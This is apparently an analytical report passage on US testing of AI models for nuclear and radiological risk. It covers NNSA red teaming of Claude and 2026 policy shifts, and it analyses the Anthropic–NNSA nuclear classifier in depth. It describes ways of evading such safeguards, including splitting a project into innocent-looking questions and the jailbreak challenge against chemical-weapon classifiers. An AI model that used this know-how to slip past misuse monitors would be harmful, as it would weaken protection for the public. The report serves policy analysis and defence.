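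The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented the memorandum as making the NNSA the government's lead tester for nuclear and radiological risk. That was a claim to authority over other agencies, and it gave the NNSA no authority over companies. A developer could refuse to hand over a model, and the 30-day limit applied only after it handed one over.

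In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate the agencies involved. Its founding members included the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists radiological and nuclear security among the subjects for joint research and testing. The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to a later update to the page.

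That month, leading US developers agreed to submit models to TRAINS before release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the administration did not disclose the terms. NIST may have omitted nuclear weapons because the Department of Energy handles them separately, as the two departments had agreed in 2024, or equally because nuclear testing had become a lower priority.

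The institute has changed its name twice. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with more attention to the commercial potential of AI. According to the Department of Commerce, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the office's agreements with companies as voluntary.

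In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. CAISSI does not run nuclear tests. But if the 2024 division of labour still holds, Commerce also negotiates the NNSA's access to models, so political pressure on the centre could affect which models the NNSA receives.

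### Why the 2026 directives leave nuclear risk out

Trump's own testing programme, which he set up on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, is about hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention nuclear or radiological risk, or give the Department of Energy a named role. It also bars reading its testing provisions as creating a compulsory licence for new models.

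The White House finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). By 10 September it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The same objection applies to the NNSA's nuclear tests, where one agency chooses the questions and marks the answers. Her proposal would be harder to apply to the NNSA, because many of the people qualified to check its tests work at its own laboratories.

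Three days after the order, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main aim is to get AI into military and intelligence work faster. It calls for testing, mainly to make sure that the systems the government adopts are reliable and secure. It also directs agencies, including the Department of Energy, to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red teaming, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and copying. The published text contains nothing about testing commercial models for nuclear misuse.

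The deadlines, the 30-day evaluations and the yearly nuclear report therefore lost their basis in June 2026. The NNSA may still run such tests, since it began doing so before Biden issued NSM-25. The White House promised a classified annex to the new memorandum by early September, which could require testing models for nuclear risks, but the remaining public commitments are weak.

| Arrangement | Does it cover nuclear and radiological risk? | Whom does it bind? | Position in late 2026 |
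|---|---|---|---|
| Energy–Commerce memorandum of understanding, August 2024 | Yes, with Energy in the lead | Nobody; it disclaims legal force | Runs to August 2029 unless a department ends it early |
| Developers' agreements with the AI Safety Institute, from August 2024 | Only indirectly, through access negotiated for Energy | Voluntary for developers | The institute, now CAISSI, still makes voluntary agreements |
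| NSM-25, October 2024 | Yes, in detail | Federal agencies, not developers | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Yes, in its founding remit | No power over developers | Active in May 2026, with a stated focus on other risks |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | Federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Not in the published text | Federal agencies | In force, with provision for a classified annex |

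Nothing in the table has ever required a developer to submit a model for nuclear testing. The Congressional Research Service warns that the 2026 order's voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The gap could be wider for nuclear risk because the government also no longer has a published duty to ask for such testing.

### The break with Anthropic

The dispute that threatened the NNSA's work with Anthropic began at the Pentagon, which in July 2025 had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or to fire weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

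About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and said military contractors could no longer do business with it. According to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, the retired general Jack Shanahan said Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings.

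The NNSA had no part in the dispute, but it was a federal agency working with Anthropic. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that an agency spokesperson, asked what would happen, said the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the president had directed. The spokesperson did not say whether the review covered red teaming.

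Distrust of Anthropic would not obviously be a reason for the government to stop testing Claude. An agency that relies on Claude for its work has to trust the company that supplies it, but red-teaming starts from the assumption that the model might be dangerous, so distrust of Anthropic would give the government more reason to examine its models. Bringing a distrusted supplier's software into a Top Secret system carries some risk, but a testing system can be kept separate from operational systems.

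The White House seems to have accepted some version of this distinction. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or alter an AI system that the government depends on. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, though the description fits the administration's complaint about it. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements." They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers, but not to the public, so the NNSA could have had permission to continue testing Claude without anyone outside the government knowing. If the testing never depended on a contract, it might not have needed an exception.

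At least one other part of the government continued sensitive testing with Anthropic after the February order, although the six months were not yet up and the testing was about cybersecurity. In June, an official said that US intelligence agencies had worked with the company on an exercise using Mythos, its most capable model at the time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Mythos identified weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, although the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

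Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House had led a thaw in relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. In June, however, the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models went offline. An agency deciding that month whether to keep working with Anthropic would have faced conflicting signals.

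In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In mid-November the September ruling still stood.

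Neither case was about testing models for nuclear risks. The designations concern Anthropic as a supplier to the military, while the Department of Energy began its review because of the president's order to all agencies. The appeals court's reasoning also fits a supplier better than a company whose model is being tested, because a company's influence over a model matters a great deal if soldiers depend on the model, but much less if the NNSA only wants to know what information the model could give a weapons builder.

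### Does the NNSA still test Claude, or anyone else's models?

There appears to be no public information on whether the NNSA still tests Claude. The NNSA confirmed in March 2026 that a review was under way, but the outcome does not appear to be public. The six-month phase-out would have ended in late August, but testing might have been exempt. The NNSA could have stopped testing Claude in March, continued throughout, or stopped and later resumed.

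The NNSA could not easily continue testing Claude without Anthropic's help. Its staff can put unclassified questions to the public version, but for classified tests of a new model, Anthropic has to supply a copy to run inside a classified system. Any copy the government already held would soon be out of date. The two models in the 2024 pilot, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far less capable than those Anthropic sells now, so a good result for them would provide little reassurance about Fable 5 or its successors.

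A long interruption to this testing would leave Anthropic with little evidence about its models' nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic said in the Claude Opus 4 system card that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on the NNSA's. The NNSA's testers were better informed than OpenAI's, but the president could order the agency to stop working with Anthropic. OpenAI could run its unclassified exams without anyone's permission.

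Anthropic appears to be the only developer that Anthropic or the NNSA has publicly identified as a partner in the NNSA's classified nuclear red teaming. Anthropic's claim to have been the first frontier developer in the programme implies that it expected others to follow, and NSM-25 required the Department of Energy to prepare for proprietary, government and open-weight models. OpenAI's system cards for o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra include no NNSA test results. The NNSA may still have tested an OpenAI model, since a developer might have to keep such a test secret.

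Other AI companies also work with the national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a push by the Trump administration for the laboratories to collaborate with frontier developers on AI-enabled science. This could make it easier to arrange testing of models for nuclear risks, because the companies and laboratories would already have contacts and perhaps shared secure systems. But using a model to speed up research does not test whether it would help someone build a bomb, so announcements of scientific partnerships should not count as evidence of nuclear red teaming.

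## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. It had built the tool with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, after about a year in which NNSA staff red-teamed Claude. The NNSA had described those tests to Anthropic only in general terms. The classifier allowed the company to use some of the government's knowledge to screen conversations with Claude without learning the secrets behind it.

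### From a list of indicators to a working tool

The NNSA supplied a list of nuclear risk indicators, the topics and technical details that mark a conversation as concerning. According to Anthropic, the agency's red teaming informed the list, which is meant to distinguish possible nuclear weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could work with it. Neither side has published it. Publishing it would show anyone trying to build a weapon which subjects worry the agency and which wording to avoid.

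Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter but hasn't said what kind of model it is. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the classifiers it uses to block help with other weapons as language models that read both the user's messages and Claude's replies. The nuclear classifier may work similarly.

The two organisations developed the tool in repeated rounds:

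1. The NNSA gave Anthropic the indicators and some example prompts.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicators into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used the examples to generate synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with the label it ought to receive. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
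4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels.
6. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the cycle began again.

### How synthetic prompts kept both sides' secrets

The most realistic test would have had NNSA experts mark real conversations, but Anthropic would have had to show its customers' chats to a nuclear weapons agency. The NNSA also could not share what its staff had typed into Claude on a Top Secret system. Anthropic says these limits on sharing between a security agency and a private company were harder to overcome than any technical problem.

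Synthetic prompts exposed no customer's conversation. Because Anthropic wrote them from material the NNSA had already agreed to share, they also contained nothing the company was not allowed to know. The NNSA could approve or correct a prompt's label without explaining its reasons.

This arrangement also avoids part of the problem that makes nuclear answers hard to grade. A cleared expert who tells a company that Claude's answer about weapon design is correct has confirmed a technical fact. Calling a question concerning reveals much less, because a question can be concerning whatever its answer is. The labels still reveal something, since anyone who could submit thousands of questions and see the labels would gradually learn where the agency draws its line. But a few hundred labels, given to a company that already had the list, reveal little by comparison.

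The method made the test partly circular, because the classifier and the test prompts both came from material the NNSA had supplied. A good score shows mainly that the classifier reproduces the agency's judgement of clear cases. It doesn't show that the indicators cover every dangerous subject, or that the classifier would recognise a disguised dangerous question.

The score may also overstate the classifier's performance. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. Anthropic has not said whether its final figures come only from prompts it hadn't used to train or revise the classifier. If some had been used that way, the classifier would probably do worse on new prompts, even ones of the same kind.

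### What the test results imply

Anthropic published three figures from what it called preliminary testing. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and gave the right label to 96.2 per cent of prompts overall. The remaining 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts passed as benign. (Axios at first reported this error the wrong way round, as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.)

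Anthropic's text does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages are enough to infer the proportions. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must equal the miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.038 = 0.052 × share concerning

Concerning prompts therefore made up about 73 per cent of the test set, or between 71 and 75 per cent allowing for rounding. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones. The real set was slightly larger. All three published figures would result from 231 concerning prompts, 12 of them missed, and 85 benign ones, though other combinations would also fit.

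The small sample matters most for the false-positive result, which rests on only about 80 benign prompts. The classifier flagged none of them, and Anthropic took this to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one benign prompt in every 100 would still have a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 without a mistake. By the usual 95 per cent standard, zero errors in 80 prompts rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7 per cent.

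The detection rate is more precise because it is based on more prompts. If the concerning prompts are treated as a random sample of all those Anthropic might have generated, the true rate is probably between about 91 and 97 per cent. That range accounts only for chance variation, not for users who phrase their questions differently from the synthetic prompts.

Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three numbers, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have been about 73 per cent accurate on this test. In real traffic, almost nobody asks for help with a bomb, so a classifier could be almost perfectly accurate by flagging nothing.

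### Why wrong flags could outnumber right ones

Anthropic describes nuclear conversations with AI systems as rare but high-stakes. It has not published how many are concerning. If, for illustration, one conversation in 100,000 were concerning, ten million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them at its tested detection rate.

The classifier would also examine nearly ten million harmless conversations, so even a small error rate would produce many wrong flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations, and roughly one flag in 106 would be correct. At 4 per cent, close to the highest rate consistent with the test results, it would wrongly flag about 400,000, and one flag in 4,200 would be correct.

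These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they apply the same error rate to every conversation. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, since the classifier is meant to distinguish those from weapons work. It is much less likely to flag a request for a soup recipe by mistake. The lower half of the table shows the figures if one conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject and the classifier never flags the others.

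| Where wrong flags can occur, in ten million conversations | False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmless conversation | 0.1% | About 10,000 | About 95 | About 0.9% |
| Any harmless conversation | 4% | About 400,000 | About 95 | About 0.02% |
| Harmless nuclear conversations only | 0.1% | About 10 | About 95 | About 90% |
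| Harmless nuclear conversations only | 4% | About 400 | About 95 | About 19% |

All the inputs except the detection rate are assumptions, and depending on their values, the classifier could be anything from excellent to nearly useless. The August 2025 test cannot show which is closer to the truth. For at least half of its flags to be correct across all traffic, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 100,000 harmless conversations. Demonstrating that would take roughly 300,000 harmless conversations with no false flags. No agency is going to check that many synthetic prompts by hand, so the only practical way to find out is to run the classifier on real traffic.

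### What happened on real traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. Axios described the amount of traffic as limited.

The classifier produced false positives on real conversations, which were messier than the synthetic ones in the test. When events in the Middle East, probably the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations from people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic reported this in the same post that presented the clean test result.

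Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second system, which it calls hierarchical summarisation, that reviews many flagged conversations together instead of judging each one alone. A question about a country's enrichment programme may look odd in isolation, but the explanation is obvious if many people ask something similar in the week of an air strike. With the added context, the system correctly identified these conversations as harmless discussion of current events.

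A second stage of this kind can make a classifier usable even if it raises too many false alarms. In the example above with 10,000 wrong flags, a review that dismissed 99 per cent of them and kept every correct one would leave about 100 wrong flags and 95 correct ones, which a small team could read. With 400,000 wrong flags, the same review would leave 4,000, and only about one in 43 of the remaining flags would be correct. Anthropic has not published how many flags its review dismisses, or how often it dismisses a correct one.

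The review also covers only what the classifier flags, so someone who splits a project into innocent-looking questions might never trigger it. Account monitoring could help if it covers a user's whole history and not only the flagged parts.

Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real problems is that it flagged the queries of some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But the prompts were meant to be concerning, which a careful attacker would avoid, and Anthropic does not say how many the testers sent or whether any got past the classifier.

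Anthropic has also not said whether the classifier ever caught a member of the public trying to get help with a weapon, and there may have been no such attempts. Missed attempts are even harder to count, because finding them would mean reading conversations that nothing had flagged.

Anthropic has published a much tougher test of its chemical weapons classifiers. In a public challenge, it asked people to get past an earlier version and extract answers to eight questions. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, four managed all eight, and each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic has published no comparable test of the nuclear classifier. Its 94.8 per cent detection rate therefore applies to prompts whose meaning is plain, and gives little idea of how the classifier would perform against someone determined to fool it.

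### Monitoring or blocking

Press accounts differ on what happens when the classifier flags a conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it can block concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, also described blocking, and said the aim was to withhold information that could help someone build a dirty bomb. FedScoop mentioned only detecting and flagging.

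Anthropic's own description supports the view that the classifier monitored conversations rather than blocking replies. In its short announcement, Anthropic wrote of building "the tools needed to monitor" for nuclear risk, and in the longer account it said that the classifier was monitoring a share of traffic. It didn't say in either that the classifier had stopped a reply. The story of the unwarned red teamers also supports this view, since they would probably have noticed if their conversations kept getting cut off. Semafor's example also looks mistaken, because the NNSA intended its indicators not to flag discussion of nuclear energy.

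The confusion is understandable because Anthropic says the classifier can identify concerning queries "in real-time", and a tool that fast could in principle block them. The company was already using other classifiers that way. Its 2025 safeguards report describes real-time classifiers that stop Claude from producing dangerous information, and slower offline ones that look for signs of misuse. Because no user is waiting for their results, the offline classifiers can use more computing power and so can be more accurate.

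Monitoring was a sensible way to begin because the false-positive rate is so uncertain. A wrong flag takes up some of a monitoring team's time. If the tool blocked replies, the same mistake would interrupt a student's reactor physics homework or a journalist's question about Iran. But monitoring doesn't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. Anthropic can only ban the user or alert the authorities afterwards, so preventing such answers depends on Claude's training to refuse.

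Monitoring only part of the traffic weakens protection against a single request more than against a long project. If Anthropic monitored a random tenth of conversations, it would flag a given concerning conversation less than 10 per cent of the time, but someone who held 20 of them would have about an 86 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. This calculation treats each conversation as an independent draw, which overstates the chance, because a classifier that misses a style of question once will probably miss it again. In its safeguards report, Anthropic expected that a non-expert working on the CBRN threats it considered most serious would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and monitoring is most likely to catch that sort of user.

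The classifier may not cover radiological misuse. Anthropic describes the indicators and test results in terms of nuclear weapons and does not mention dirty bombs. Salem's account suggests wider coverage, but its only source for this is Anthropic's announcement. However, Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* sought someone to build detection systems for threats ranging from nuclear proliferation to "AI-enabled radiological risks".

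### The classifier's status in 2026

Anthropic appears to have published no new results for the classifier since August 2025. When Anthropic announced its Genesis Mission partnership that December, it listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the Department of Energy. This most likely means that the joint development had finished, not that Anthropic had abandoned the classifier, since a company wouldn't normally present an abandoned safeguard as an achievement.

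In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier. It runs on the company's own systems, and Anthropic already had the indicators. Salem mentioned the project when reporting that the Department of Energy was reviewing its work with the company, but the department did not say how the review would affect the project. The greater risk is that the classifier becomes outdated. Without the NNSA, Anthropic could still adjust it as people's questions change and Claude becomes more capable, but nobody with access to nuclear secrets would be able to confirm for the company that the new labels were right.

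A July 2026 job advertisement is indirect evidence that Anthropic still monitors for nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) says that the analyst will take charge of monitoring in this area, read real conversations to decide whether they are benign research or a credible attempt at harm, and help engineers improve the detection models. The wording implies that monitoring was already under way. The advertisement explicitly covers radiological harms but does not name the classifier built with the NNSA.

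The job also shows that people make much of the final judgement. Applicants need a degree in a physics or nuclear field, or relevant experience, and must make decisions under time pressure. Familiarity with NNSA guidelines is an advantage. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent various kinds of misuse.

Anthropic says much less about nuclear risk in its descriptions of its newest models. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, lists the subjects that the model's classifiers flag: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published that September, reports weapons tests only for chemical and biological risks.

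None of this shows that Anthropic dropped the nuclear classifier. The lists cover safeguards that intervene while someone is using Claude, so they could easily leave out a tool that monitors in the background. The September card mentions offline monitoring and investigation among the protections that Anthropic adds in production, but doesn't specify which subjects these cover. Anthropic most likely still runs the classifier or a successor to it, and could clarify this with one sentence in a system card.

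### Adoption by other developers

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and that it hoped other developers would build similar safeguards. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

No other developer appears to have said publicly that it adopted the classifier or built its own from the NNSA's indicators. A company could have done either without announcing it, since developers do not describe every safeguard and might not want to publicize this one. There is some evidence that OpenAI has done neither, because the first classifier that scans conversations with GPT-6 Astra does not look for nuclear subjects.

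It is also unclear what Anthropic offered to share. A description of the method would let another company repeat the process. The indicators would save that company much of the work, but they came from the NNSA, which may want to help decide who receives them. The finished classifier would be the quickest to install, but a company using it with a different model would still need to test it, because its users would ask different questions and its model would answer differently.

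Anthropic offered a blueprint for safeguards that other developers could build "in partnership with NNSA", which sounds harder to adopt than its spokesperson suggested. A company following it would need the agency to supply indicators, approve its test labels and help again with each revision. The NNSA has no public duty to do this, and smaller developers, with fewer contacts in government, would find it hardest to arrange.

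A company may also see little reason to adopt such a classifier. Nuclear conversations are rare, attackers still need fissile material, and some critics doubt that chatbots add much to the threat. However, a monitoring tool costs little compared with most safeguards, and an attacker whom Claude's monitors detect can move to another company's model.

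## The Frontier Model Forum's workshops with nuclear security experts

Anthropic said it would share its classifier work with the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's own nuclear project focused on the security of nuclear sites. In 2025 the Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) brought AI developers together with specialists in protecting those sites to consider whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. Austria's foreign ministry and an American research institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, set up the VCDNP in 2010. The experts expected AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones. Both papers from the meetings gave the nuclear sector much of the responsibility for responding.

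### The meetings and the two papers

The Forum and the VCDNP held virtual meetings in July and October 2025 and consulted other experts separately. On 2 December they held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion, just before the IAEA opened its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. The panel's speakers included an official from the IAEA's division of nuclear security and an analyst from the INTERPOL unit that works to prevent radiological and nuclear terrorism.

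The December events took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers do not appear to have published an attendee list for the earlier meetings either. Outsiders therefore can't tell which AI companies took part, or how many people expressed a view attributed to "some experts".

Lackner and Kara published their paper on the day of the panel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on frontier AI and nuclear security followed on 30 January. The two papers agree on most points, but both draw on the same discussions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Forum also paid for the workshop series. Kara appeared on the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager, while Lackner is a former senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA. Lackner and Kara describe their paper as independent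 research and the views in it as their own.

### Why the workshops left weapon design out

The experts avoided much of the secrecy problem by focusing on the stage before weapon design, when an attacker does not yet have nuclear material. To judge whether a model would help someone plan a theft, an expert needs to know how operators protect the material, but not how a bomb works.

The Forum says this choice "effectively" avoids the problem. That is a little too strong, because the Forum acknowledges later in the same document that much of the important information about security procedures and weaknesses at nuclear facilities is also sensitive or classified, depending on the country and site.

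These secrets are more scattered than those of weapon design. The physics of a bomb is the same everywhere, so a single agency such as the NNSA can assess a model's answers about it. Each nuclear facility has its own security arrangements, and no single body could assess answers about all of them. But testers could assess attack planning using an invented site and invented versions of the documents a real site would publish.

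The workshops' narrow scope left out state weapons programmes and attacks on AI systems that operators install in their own plants. It also left out groups that buy stolen material, because the workshops considered only theft from stores inside nuclear facilities. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026), a VCDNP paper published the day before the Forum's update, addresses the broader question of how AI could affect the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

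The most questionable omission is radioactive sources. Lackner and Kara acknowledge in a footnote that AI raises the same concern about facilities holding highly radioactive material, and say they left these facilities out to keep the project well defined. But hospitals and factories with such sources are generally less well protected than stores of weapons-usable material, and radiological misuse is where Gupta and colleagues later found uplift in their Amazon study.

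### Theft and sabotage

The nuclear security experts consistently named two outcomes as the most severe. One was theft from a facility's stores of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a nuclear device, which mostly means Category I material. The other was sabotage of a facility's critical systems that releases enough radiation to severely harm people and the environment.

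Defining these outcomes helps AI developers because a test for "nuclear risk" in general could measure almost anything. A developer can instead test whether a model makes either outcome more likely. Deciding how much harm should count is still difficult. Lackner and Kara use the IAEA's term "unacceptable radiological consequences", but each state sets that level for itself. A company that sells the same model in many countries can't adopt every state's definition, although states generally mean harm to people beyond the site's perimeter.

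The Frontier Model Forum lists three AI capabilities that could, in theory, weaken existing protections:

- **Synthesising public information.** A model could combine large amounts of scattered material about a facility and draw conclusions that no single document contains.
- **Planning attacks.** A model might help someone develop and refine a complicated plan, including by comparing different scenarios.
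- **Manipulating people and systems.** A model could produce convincing false messages or data to deceive staff, or help an attacker find and exploit insiders.

Persuasion, planning and hacking are not specific to nuclear facilities. A model with these skills could also help someone attack a dam or a chemical plant, so developers can learn something about nuclear risk from more general tests of these skills.

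The third capability may deserve more attention than the Forum gives it. Insiders are often involved in nuclear theft and sabotage, so a model that helped an outsider recruit or deceive an employee could be more dangerous than one that was good at reading planning documents. Nobody has published evidence on whether current models can help recruit or deceive nuclear staff, who receive security training that most people don't.

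### Would AI only speed up existing threats?

The Forum's main judgement is that AI may act as a "powerful accelerant" for people who already want to attack nuclear sites, more than as a source of new threats. Lackner and Kara, who explain the reasoning in more detail, divide an attack into three stages, which are choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying out the attack. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most with the first two, which depend heavily on information. At the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still need to be physically present to complete the attack.

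The workshops gathered expert opinion and did not test any models, and the Forum calls its analysis preliminary. Some participants doubted that the newest models would add much, since software could already search large collections of documents quickly.

The Amazon study found no material uplift in its nuclear arm, which gives the sceptics some support. It did not cover sabotage, and a written plan is only part of an attack, but the study is the closest thing to a public test of what the workshops discussed.

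Speeding up an existing threat can still be serious. If a plan that once took a team of specialists now takes one determined person, many more people could attempt it. The Forum accepts that AI could reduce the expertise and resources an attacker needs. Participants in the December panel discussion went further and raised the possibility that AI could give less sophisticated attackers new capabilities, citing the rise in cybercrime as an example.

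The judgement also originated more than a year ago, and AI has improved most in an area the Forum wrote little about. Lackner and Kara mentioned that models which write code could help with cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, either alone or in support of a physical attack, but the Forum did not list hacking as a separate capability. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). OpenAI later judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

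Operators isolate the most important control systems from outside networks, so better hacking does not automatically cause a radiation release. It helps even less with theft, since someone still has to carry the material out of the building. The Forum's judgement therefore holds up better for theft than for sabotage. An updated version would probably have to say that AI has fundamentally changed the threat of cyberattacks, at least from attackers who previously had no serious hacking ability.

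### Strengthening facilities or restricting models

The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear facilities may be a more appropriate focus than AI capabilities, because obtaining material is the main obstacle and inherently harmful nuclear knowledge is difficult to identify.

The first part of this argument is a good reason for developers not to spend all their effort on questions about weapon physics, but it does not justify paying less attention to requests for help planning a theft. The workshops dealt mainly with knowledge of how to get past the protection around the material, which bears directly on the obstacle the Forum considers most important.

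There are better arguments for putting facilities first. Stronger security protects against attackers who never use AI and those who use an open-weight model without safeguards. Lackner and Kara add that some developers will always release inadequately protected models, whether out of haste, ignorance of the risk or malice. A limited number of facilities hold Category I material, and all of them already have guards and regulators, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model.

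The Forum represents companies that would have to pay for restrictions on models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. This is a reason to examine its argument closely, but probably not to dismiss it. Lackner comes from the nuclear security community, and she and Kara also assign that community the larger share of the work.

Facilities and the international guidance for them change slowly, which is the main weakness of relying on them. Even Britain, which has a long-established regulator, has trouble keeping up. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation reported in October 2026 that the nuclear sector was safe and secure but that its cyber security maturity was below expected levels (nuclear-news, *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership*, 2026). Three months earlier, the government's National Risk Register had listed AI-enhanced cyberattacks and insiders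 among the threats to civil nuclear plants (Pashby, *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, 2026).

People in the sector share this concern. At a VCDNP workshop in June 2026, nuclear regulators, equipment suppliers and AI specialists discussed how to manage AI's effects on cyber security. According to the VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026), a central worry was that regulators were lagging behind AI developers and that nuclear security professionals were falling behind their adversaries in AI capabilities.

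A developer can add a classifier much faster than a nuclear operator can replace a control system and get the regulator's approval. Restrictions on the best closed models can therefore provide some protection while facilities improve, and they are most valuable before open-weight models catch up. Eventually, facilities have to be secure against someone with an unrestricted model. The Forum's emphasis therefore makes more sense as a long-term plan than as a guide to what developers should do this year.

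### What safeguards on a model could catch

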